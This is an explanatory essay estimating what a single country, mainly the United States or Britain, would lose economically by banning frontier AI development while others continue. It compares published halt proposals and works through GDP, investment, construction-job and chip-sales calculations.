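# The economic cost to a country of halting frontier AI development alone

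## What a national halt would ban and what counts as its cost

A national halt to frontier AI development is a law that bans building the most capable general-purpose AI systems in one country, or allows it only under licence, while other countries continue. Its supporters want it as a first step towards preventing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have drafted bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The two countries stand to lose different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest cloud companies are American, whereas Britain's best-known frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, is owned by the American company Alphabet, and British businesses rely heavily on American models.

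A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A company trains the network by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusting every parameter to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The company then trains the model further on tasks such as writing code or answering questions, reinforcing whatever produced good results. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations.

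Inference is the computation that runs a trained model for users. Companies pay for training up front and earn revenue from inference. Largely the same chips can do both, so a company that may no longer train models can still use its machines for inference.

### What the published plans ask of one country

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has a plan called *A Narrow Path*. Its first stage, Phase 0, sets out laws and institutions that countries should adopt at once to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International oversight comes in Phase 1. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, ControlAI's founder called the 20 years a "forcing function" because a specific number let the drafters ask whether the measures would last that long. Miotti insisted that other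 AI development would continue in the meantime, and expected AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence. Miotti is an advocate of the plan, but if that forecast is right, a ban on superintelligence alone gives up less than it seems to.

Phase 0 combines four prohibitions with a licensing system, and ControlAI has put both into short briefs for legislators. The American version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that improves or develops other AI, AI that escapes the computing environment its operators set for it, and AI whose developer cannot make a robust safety case. Companies would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which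 would be approved automatically if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence. The UK brief of the same title keeps both thresholds and gives the job of regulator to the AI Security Institute, a government body that so far only advises.

Many more organisations would have to deal with the regulator than would ever train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a data centre with about a hundred of them would need a compute licence. Running constantly at full speed, those chips would take more than three years to reach the training threshold.

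The ban on AI improving AI, one of the four prohibitions, could also cost more than its brevity suggests. Miotti's clear case of what it would forbid is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5, and Miotti noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already say they use their current systems to speed up their engineers. Using AI to transcribe meetings or design chips would stay legal, and courts would settle the cases in between. An estimate that assumes business as usual plus a licence would omit the cost of banning a way of working that leading laboratories already use.

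*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill by Sanders and Casar, goes further. It would ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. People who break the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. On a strict reading, some models now in use might qualify, and the agency's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligence. Low estimates of the cost of a halt assume that existing models stay legal, so anyone estimating the cost of this bill has to decide first whether the definition covers them.

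*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also describes four options for the United States acting alone. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. The group regards this pause as a stopgap. The second option would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for new capabilities. The third would let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The fourth would limit the risk that independent assessors attribute to each company. Under all four, companies could keep selling access to their existing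 models.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits on AI that are meant to start in one country and eventually cover all of them. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* sets a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation used to produce any model and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which it runs. Below the caps, developers would have to report runs above 10^25 FLOP, face strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and obtain licences with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Aguirre treats prohibition mainly as an international task, because a company can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

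In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre proposes that the United States move first. The executive branch would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other governments to do the same and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies would begin registering runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States would then make an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. Developers could train narrow systems below the cap without permission. Aguirre gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a system that is very capable but not general.

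The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted an agreement for several countries to adopt together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Existing AI would stay in use. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, a number that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better training methods.

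That is a low ceiling. Scher and colleagues put the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Their agreement would have forbidden both, though neither would have needed a training licence from ControlAI's regulator. They accept that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They do not recommend that one country adopt the limit alone, because they think a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months if the United States paused by itself. An estimate that applies their threshold to a single country therefore covers a policy they did not propose.

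### Three versions of the ban

For costing purposes the texts reduce to three versions. All three prohibit superintelligence, and they differ in how much else they stop.

| Version | What stops | What stays legal | Nearest published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Work on superintelligence | Frontier training under licence; running existing models; specialised systems | ControlAI |
| Frontier freeze | Training any new general-purpose model beyond the capability of the best existing ones | Running existing models; training new ones up to that level; specialised systems | AI Futures Project |
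| Compute cap | All training above a fixed FLOP limit, set below today's largest runs | Running existing models; any training under the limit, including specialised systems small enough to fit | Scher and colleagues |

The proposals match these versions only loosely. The AI Futures Project's pause would leave no computing power for training of any kind, whereas a frontier freeze lets a company train a cheaper model that equals today's best, so prices can keep falling even though capability does not improve. Aguirre would also cap inference, which none of the three versions limits. His training limit of 10^27 FLOP is a compute cap in the table's sense only if today's largest runs exceed it. If they do not, the limit costs little until companies plan runs of that size. The Sanders–Casar bill is roughly a frontier freeze of unknown length followed by a narrow ban, provided that existing models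 fall outside its definition.

Under a compute cap, whether companies could keep updating existing models would depend on how the regulator counts computation. Aguirre's rule adds a model's original training to the total for every later update. With that rule and a low cap, nobody could legally update a large existing model, and its knowledge would slowly go out of date. If the regulator counted only the new computation, companies could keep today's models current for years. The regulator would face the same choice with distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Aguirre's rule adds the large model's training to the small model's total.

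The ranking of the three versions by severity may change over time, because training methods improve and a fixed amount of computation produces more capability each year. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article for ControlAI, cite figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI: the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, but better methods also reduced the computation needed, which is what a FLOP limit counts. A compute cap is probably the harshest version on its first day, but it could in time allow models that a frontier freeze would still forbid. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason, and a country that copied their limit without the research rules would face a smaller economic loss and get a weaker ban.

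### Length, notice and the rest of the world

The estimator also has to specify how long the ban lasts. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance separates a short pause from a long moratorium, and the two would have different kinds of economic effects. A company can keep its staff and buildings through a two-year pause by selling what it already has, but it will not wait indefinitely. The two useful cases to cost are a two-year halt, by a country that expects either to win others over or to resume, and an indefinite ban, which is roughly the decades-long halt that Miotti and MIRI have in mind. The Sanders–Casar pause fits neither case exactly because it ends when an agency finishes its rules, and investors would have to guess the date.

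Advance notice changes both the cost of a ban and how that cost appears in the data. A sudden ban would strand half-finished training runs and half-built data centres, while a year's notice would give companies time to finish them, rush through the largest run they can manage, or move. The AI Futures Project warns that even under its pause, companies might generate data early for use in later training. Share prices would fall when investors came to believe in the ban, and might hardly move on the day it took effect. Bills have already been drafted in both countries, so current prices may already reflect a little of the effect.

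The last assumption is that other countries continue. A British halt would barely change the world frontier, but an American one would probably slow it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. That is twice the six months in Scher and colleagues' draft, and both figures are judgements. They affect the cost because they determine how long American customers under a freeze would still have the best model in the world. Aguirre's version of a pause would bind anyone using American-made chips, so if Washington could enforce it, it would also stop much of the training in other countries.

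### What counts as a cost

Every cost of a ban is the difference between two forecasts, one with the ban and one without it. The forecast without the ban is the baseline, and any error in it carries over into the estimated cost. Suppose a country produces goods and services worth $1,000 billion this year, and forecasters expect $1,030 billion next year without a ban and $1,020 billion with one. The ban would cost $10 billion even though the economy would still grow by $20 billion, because the cost is measured against next year's baseline, not this year's output.

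That $10 billion is a loss of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, including by foreign-owned companies. National income is what the country's residents earn at home and abroad. If $4 billion of the lost output would have gone to foreign shareholders as profit, national income falls by only $6 billion. The difference could be large for Britain, since Google DeepMind's profits ultimately belong to Alphabet's shareholders.

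Welfare is a broader measure. It covers how much better or worse off residents are, in money terms, including effects that no market records. Suppose users would have paid $3 billion more for next year's better AI services than the companies would have charged. Users would lose that benefit too, bringing the welfare loss to $9 billion. The reduced risk of catastrophe, which is the purpose of the ban, would also count as a gain in welfare, but it is a benefit to weigh against the economic cost rather than part of that cost.

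Some losses are transfers, in which one party loses what another in the same country gains. If data centres buy less electricity and its price drops, households might pay $2 billion less and domestic power companies earn $2 billion less. That is a cost to the power companies but not to the country as a whole. Adding lost tax revenue to lost national income would count the same loss twice. If national income falls by $6 billion, of which the government would have collected $1.5 billion in tax, the country's loss is still $6 billion.

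Finally, a loss in ten years' time counts for less than the same loss today. Present value is what future gains or losses are worth today, after discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a welfare loss of $9 billion one year from now has a present value of 9/1.03, or about $8.7 billion. If the loss recurs for two years and then stops, the total is about $17 billion. If it recurs for ever, the total is 9/0.03, or $300 billion, and a discount rate of 5% would cut that to $180 billion. The $17 billion and $300 billion totals differ only in how long the loss lasts, so when two published estimates disagree by a factor of ten or more, their assumptions about duration are a good place to look first. The two-year total may also be too low, because a country that resumes training after two years could stay behind its baseline for a while longer.

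### ControlAI's argument from narrowness

Leahy and Alfour argue that a country can ban superintelligence alone without the economic harm that a broader ban would cause. They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, the technologies, techniques and resources critical to building it, and discuss two of these: computing power and existing AI systems. Precursors are also used in warfare, biology, mathematics and software development, where AI now does a large part of the work. A country that gave them up alone would weaken itself economically and militarily and would have to trust its rivals to follow. Leahy and Alfour believe that nobody could control superintelligence and that it would threaten the country that built it. They therefore propose that each country ban superintelligence at once, without waiting for others, and restrict precursors only through agreements that take effect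 when enough countries have joined.

This argument is fairly persuasive against banning data centres but less relevant to frontier training. Much of the economic dispute is about models like next year's best, which would be neither superintelligence nor a system now in circulation. ControlAI's briefs would require licences for such models, so the cost would depend on how readily the regulator granted them. The briefs also ask a single country to license its computing power, a precursor, before any other country does. Licensing is far milder than a ban, but it would still have some economic cost.

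A second difficulty is that even a narrow ban could reduce investment. Leahy and Alfour's article points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have said publicly that they are building superintelligence. If investors buy shares and finance data centres partly in the hope that these companies will succeed, a law that ends that hope will end some of the investment, even though every existing machine and model stays legal. How much investment would end is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the text of the law. The effect on productivity is also an empirical question. The narrow ban costs little if firms can get most of the available gains from existing models and licensed successors, but it could cost nearly as much as a freeze if the large gains need autonomous systems close to the ones it forbids.

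Companies might also relocate. Leahy and Alfour argue that American companies would respond to a ban on data centres by building them abroad. Companies intent on superintelligence could respond to a narrow ban the same way, and Aguirre raises this objection to local prohibitions in general. Fewer companies would have a reason to leave under a narrow ban, since most could continue under licence, but those that left might be among the largest. Leahy and Alfour's claim that a narrow ban would cost little depends on its effects on investment, productivity and relocation, and they give no figures for any of these.

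## Counting the lost investment and GDP growth

Investment is the part of the cost with the most published estimates, and they vary widely. Economists have attributed anywhere from almost none to 92% of recent American growth to AI. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat imported chips and which purchases they count as AI. These estimates also reflect how fast AI investment has grown, whereas the cost of a ban depends on how much investment would stop and how much each dollar of it adds to GDP. Anyone estimating that cost has to judge how much would stop.

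### How a data centre enters GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtract imports. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $9 billion. It spends $3 billion on the building, power supply and cooling, and $6 billion on servers, $5 billion of it on imported ones. Investment rises by $9 billion, imports rise by $5 billion, and GDP rises by the remaining $4 billion.

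Subtracting imports removes foreign production already included in the investment figure, but it can make imports sound harmful. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the Russian firm Eyler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026. Without those imports, though, the investment that used them would have disappeared too. A ban that stopped the $9 billion data centre would also stop $5 billion of imports, so GDP would fall by $4 billion.

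The national accounts count research and software as investment, whether a company buys the software or writes its own. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI records the expense as research and development, the training run counts as investment. A ban on frontier training would therefore remove some investment directly, even if no data centre were cancelled. A household's ChatGPT subscription, by contrast, counts as consumption, while a company's is an input to whatever the company sells.

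### The first quarter of 2026, worked through

The American accounts have no line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a research note from the Federal Reserve, approximate one by combining software, computers and peripheral equipment, data centres, and power facilities. The main part of their formula for each category is:

contribution = 100 × 4 × (category's share of GDP in the previous quarter) × (category's real growth in the quarter)

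A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes 100 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.2 percentage points, to GDP growth. The 4 turns quarterly growth into an annual rate, which is how the government reports it. A second term, usually tiny, corrects for compounding.

Soto and colleagues apply the same formula to imports and exports of computers, peripherals and parts. Some imported computers go to households and are not AI investment, so the economists count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If a country imported $80 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, they would count two thirds of its computer imports.

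Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and that AI investment contributed about 0.73 points of that after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports, which implies about 1.18 points before the subtraction. AI's share of growth was 56% before imports and 35% after. In an economy of about $30 trillion, the 0.73 points raised annualized output by about $55 billion from the previous quarter.

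AI's share of GDP growth is a poor number to put into a cost estimate, because it rises sharply whenever the rest of the economy has a bad quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports, and net imports reduced that to 0.14. When officials published their third estimate for the first quarter of 2026, they put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.5%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026), which would make AI's share 28%. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that they have since revised growth down to 0.2%, which would raise AI's share to 70% even though its contribution is the same 0.14 points.

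The figure of 0.73 points could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the Federal Reserve calculation includes software and power facilities that have nothing to do with AI. The calculation also does not subtract imports of AI products other than computer hardware, such as cooling and electrical equipment. These were about half of AI imports in 2025, and AI products made up 23% of all American imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. The figure could be too low because the calculation leaves out research, which includes much of the direct spending on training.

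Epoch AI, a research group, partly addresses this problem by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributing only the growth above it to AI. This is closer to what the estimator needs, because offices would keep buying ordinary computers under any of the three bans. But the old trend becomes a less reliable guide each year.

### Why the published figures differ

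The 92% figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman and covers the first half of 2025. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, Furman attributed that share of the increase in demand to information processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, points out that information processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Wells (2026), in the Richmond Fed article *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, gives the same 92% as the share of GDP growth due to AI investments. GDP growth was also low, averaging 1.6% over the two quarters in the figures available at the time and about 2% in the revised figures. Dividing the same investment growth by the revised average would give roughly 72%.

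Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports from much the same categories. This reduced the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. They found a contribution of 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures work out closer to 15%. They also added up the value each industry produced, which includes the services existing data centres sell. By this measure, technology industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of the year.

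Economists who subtract imports still disagree about how much AI investment added to GDP growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs concluded that imports cancelled it out entirely. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points, arguing that Goldman left out buildings, other equipment and the AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Morningstar would raise the figure to 0.6 points because it thinks official data undermeasure IT equipment. Including the omitted categories is sound accounting, but the 0.6 figure depends on Morningstar's own view of how far the official data are wrong.

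Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out much of the volatility. Before imports are subtracted, technology investment accounts for 50.2% of growth under the broadest definition and 44% if only computers and software are counted. Subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors, adjusted for the sharp rise in chip prices, lowers the 44% to 36%. Some of the remaining investment has little to do with AI, so Knightley estimates that AI investment accounts for about a third of growth.

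The asset manager Apollo gives a higher figure for 2026. In its economics newsletter, *The Daily Spark*, Slok (2026) estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth over the latest three quarters, or 65% of the roughly 2% growth. Slok says that the figure does not subtract imports. It is also cumulative, equivalent to an annual rate of about 1.7 points, so it is not directly comparable with the Federal Reserve's 0.73.

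The latest data cover the third quarter of 2026. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. That revision is larger than AI's net contribution in the first quarter. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Research and development grew at 7.5% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

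Using the revised data, Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, for a net contribution near zero. But his calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is domestic work. Some imported equipment may also have been stockpiled. Kommersant links the rise in imports to American tariffs due on 4 December, and James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), found that inventories contributed most to the change in growth from the previous quarter. Chinn's comparison would count a stockpiled server as an import but not as investment. The near-zero result therefore probably understates what AI investment normally adds to growth.

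| Source | Period | Investment counted | Imports subtracted | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment; software | None | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment; software | Technology goods | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers; software; data centres; power | Computers and parts | 0.73 points (35%) |
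| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers; software | Computers and semiconductors | 36% |
| Slok | Latest three quarters, November 2026 | AI investment, mostly software and computers | None | 1.3 points in total (65%) |
| Chinn, Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers; software | Computers and semiconductors | About zero |

In most import-adjusted estimates, AI accounts for between a sixth and a third of GDP growth. That is a large share for one technology, but it leaves most growth to the rest of the economy.

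### What a ban would remove

A small contribution to growth does not imply a small loss from a ban. If AI investment held steady at $600 billion a year, it would add nothing to growth, yet a law that stopped a quarter of it would still reduce GDP. The estimator should therefore begin with the level of investment:

lost output = annual AI investment × share lost × domestic content

Goldman Sachs puts American AI investment in 2026 at nearly $600 billion, about 2% of GDP, according to 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026). Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, estimate that capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will total $892 billion that year. Using this full amount to estimate American losses would overstate them, even before the import adjustment, because these companies also build data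 centres abroad and buy things other than AI equipment. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

The domestic content of a data centre depends mostly on its servers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that deploying a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million in total, roughly two thirds of it for the rack itself. If a tenth of the rack's value and all of the other spending are domestic, domestic content is about 40%. The Federal Reserve figures imply 62% for the first quarter of 2026 and 19% for the quarter before, but shipment dates distort both. Software and research have much higher domestic content than servers, so a ban that mainly cut research would cost more per dollar of lost spending. A range of 25% to 60% for domestic content seems reasonable.

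The share of investment lost is the least certain number in the formula, and the shares below are illustrative assumptions. Only part of this investment serves frontier training, and much of the rest serves users of existing models. A narrow ban would leave frontier training legal under licence, so the country would mainly lose projects that made sense only as bets on superintelligence. A frontier freeze would end the training of more capable models and some of the investment in serving their future customers. A compute cap would also stop companies from training large replacements for today's models, which would reduce demand further.

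| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI investment lost | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Spending lost per year | $30 billion | $150 billion | $240 billion |
| Output lost at 40% domestic content | $12 billion | $60 billion | $96 billion |
| Output lost as a share of GDP | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Plausible range for share lost | 0–15% | 10–50% | 20–70% |
| Resulting range for output lost | $0–54 billion | $15–180 billion | $30–252 billion |

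The ranges overlap a great deal. A narrow ban that frightened investors could cost more than a freeze they had expected and planned for.

Britain has much less of this investment to lose. AI added only about 0.1–0.2% to GDP there over the past year, according to Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth*. If the same shares applied to that increase, a narrow ban would cost 0.005–0.01% of British GDP, a frontier freeze 0.025–0.05%, and a compute cap 0.04–0.08%. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, the freeze would cost £0.75–1.5 billion. This is closer to a minimum than a central estimate because it counts one year's increase in AI activity rather than its total level. Britain's frontier work is also largely research at Google DeepMind, which a freeze would affect more than it would affect data centres serving British users.

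A halt would lower the growth rate only briefly. Suppose American GDP would have grown by 2% every year, and a freeze permanently lowers its level by 0.2%. Growth drops to about 1.8% in the first year and then returns to 2%, from a slightly lower starting point. Subtracting 0.2 points from growth every year would overstate the loss about tenfold after a decade. If the halt ended after two years, growth would then exceed the baseline for a while as investment recovered.

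The loss could still widen if AI investment would otherwise have kept rising. Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to increase from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If American investment grew at the same pace, the freeze would cost about $98 billion in 2027 instead of $60 billion. Yet Goldman also expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to peak at about 1.5% of American GDP in the last quarter of 2026 and then decline, according to 方's *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (2026). The two forecasts cover different companies and places, but they imply quite different baselines for estimating the loss. If investment would have fallen even without a ban, the estimate should not attribute the whole decline to the ban.

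### Construction jobs

Construction employs more people locally than any other part of AI investment, but its jobs end when the buildings are finished. A ban would end those jobs sooner and cancel some later projects. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, about a third of the cost of a data centre goes on land, buildings, electrical systems, cooling and other infrastructure. If the $150 billion that a freeze removes were all data-centre spending, that third would be $50 billion. If half of that pays for building work, and every $250,000 of building work employs one person for a year, the freeze would eliminate about 100,000 construction jobs while the lower spending lasted. Under the same assumptions, a narrow ban would eliminate 20,000 jobs and a compute cap 160,000. The true numbers would probably be lower, since some of the lost investment would be in software and research.

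Whether those workers would stay unemployed depends on why other construction is weak. Knightley finds that data centres and power generation are the only kinds of construction in which spending is growing. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, mentions widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers. Rainey says that data centres have crowded out housebuilding, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Housebuilders could hire many of the workers quickly if Rainey is right, but would wait until mortgage rates fell if Wiseman is. In either case, electricians in a town with one half-built data centre might have to move to find work.

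### Spending, welfare and idle resources

Even a correct figure for lost output does not measure the loss of welfare, because investment is what a country gives up now to have something later. Suppose the $9 billion data centre would have produced services with a present value of $10 billion, after running costs. If the resources needed to build it are worth $9 billion in other uses, cancelling the project costs the country $1 billion. If the services would have been worth only $8 billion, the country gains $1 billion by cancelling, though GDP still falls in the year when construction would have taken place.

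The size of the temporary loss depends on the multiplier, which is the total change in output, including knock-on effects, for each dollar of spending that starts or stops. Chinn suggests that the multiplier might be small for AI imports, because the United States makes few substitutes for them, and perhaps also for capital spending other than data-centre and power-station construction. Lower interest rates could also offset part of the loss. Morningstar notes that AI's boost to demand may have led to tighter monetary policy instead of faster growth. If so, a ban would allow rates to fall, and other investment would fill some of the gap.

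How long resources are assumed to stay idle can matter more than everything else in the calculation. If the freeze costs $60 billion of output every year forever, the present value of the loss at a 3% discount rate is $2 trillion. If workers and capital move to other uses and make up half of the annual loss in the second year and all of it from the third, the present value is about $87 billion. The larger figure is right only if the electricians, engineers and money that would have gone into frontier AI stay idle permanently, which is hard to believe in an economy where builders already struggle to hire.

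## Estimating the losses of chipmakers and cloud providers

Much of the investment that a ban would stop pays for AI chips and the data centres that house them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and instead rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which buy chips from Nvidia or design their own. If a law stopped the laboratories from training, they would rent fewer machines, and the cloud companies would order fewer chips. The cloud companies would also cut rental prices to fill idle machines, which would attract more inference. The loss therefore depends on how much computing now goes to training and how much of it other customers would take over.

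### How laboratories divide their computing

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D here means training and the experiments leading up to it. Other estimates put R&D's share slightly higher. Epoch AI reported a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025, or 55% of the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. In an analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI assumed that inference took 40%, leaving 60% for everything else.

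Anthropic devotes a higher share of its computing to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of it served customers. Although only an estimate, this is probably the best evidence available, because the company disclosed it to investors before selling shares. The line between R&D and serving customers is also blurred, because much of the later training consists of running the model to produce answers and reinforcing the good ones. A central figure of 60% for R&D, with a range of 50% to 70%, fits both companies.

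Only a small part of that R&D is the final training run that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the R&D computing bills of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, from their share-sale documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the hourly rental price. Final runs made up 12.3% of R&D computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share, for example, would be about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

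A law that stopped only the final training run would directly affect about 6% of a laboratory's computing (9.6% of 60%). But a company has little reason to pay for experiments if it may never train the model they were meant to improve. A freeze or a cap could therefore end anywhere from a tenth to nearly all of R&D, depending on how much of the experimental work is useful for cheaper or specialised models.

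### Nvidia's exposure

Nvidia had sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93%. Hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia also depends on indirect customers. In its annual report, it mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very likely OpenAI, but it is unclear from the wording whether the share was above 10%.

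The laboratories' share of all AI computing roughly indicates how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on them. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide if new chips take three months to install, which would give the five laboratories 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the share rises to 51%. Most of the rest probably serves smaller AI companies, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

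Multiplying 38% by the 60% that goes to R&D gives 23% of the world's AI computing. The share of new sales is probably higher, because the leading laboratories have been expanding faster than everyone else. If a laboratory starts the year with 10% of the world's chips and quadruples its stock while the world's stock triples, it gets 15% of the new chips. OpenAI grew at about that pace in 2025. A reasonable estimate of training's share of new sales seems to be 30%, with a range of 20% to 40%. That may be too high for Nvidia, because Google DeepMind uses Google's own chips and about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 ran on Amazon's.

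### A formula for lost sales

lost sales = annual sales × training share × share banned × (1 − share resold)

The share resold is the part of the unwanted capacity that other customers take for inference. Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, based on four times the latest quarter's sales. If 30% of that supports frontier R&D, $129 billion of annual sales depend on it. If a frontier freeze ends 60% of this R&D, $77 billion of those sales are at risk, and if other customers take half of the chips, Nvidia loses $39 billion. The shares banned and the three levels of resale in the table are assumptions.

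| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier R&D computing banned | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Sales lost per year if nothing is resold | $13 billion | $77 billion | $103 billion |
| Sales lost if half is resold | $6 billion | $39 billion | $52 billion |
| Sales lost if 90% is resold | $1 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of data-centre sales lost if half is resold | 1.5% | 9% | 12% |

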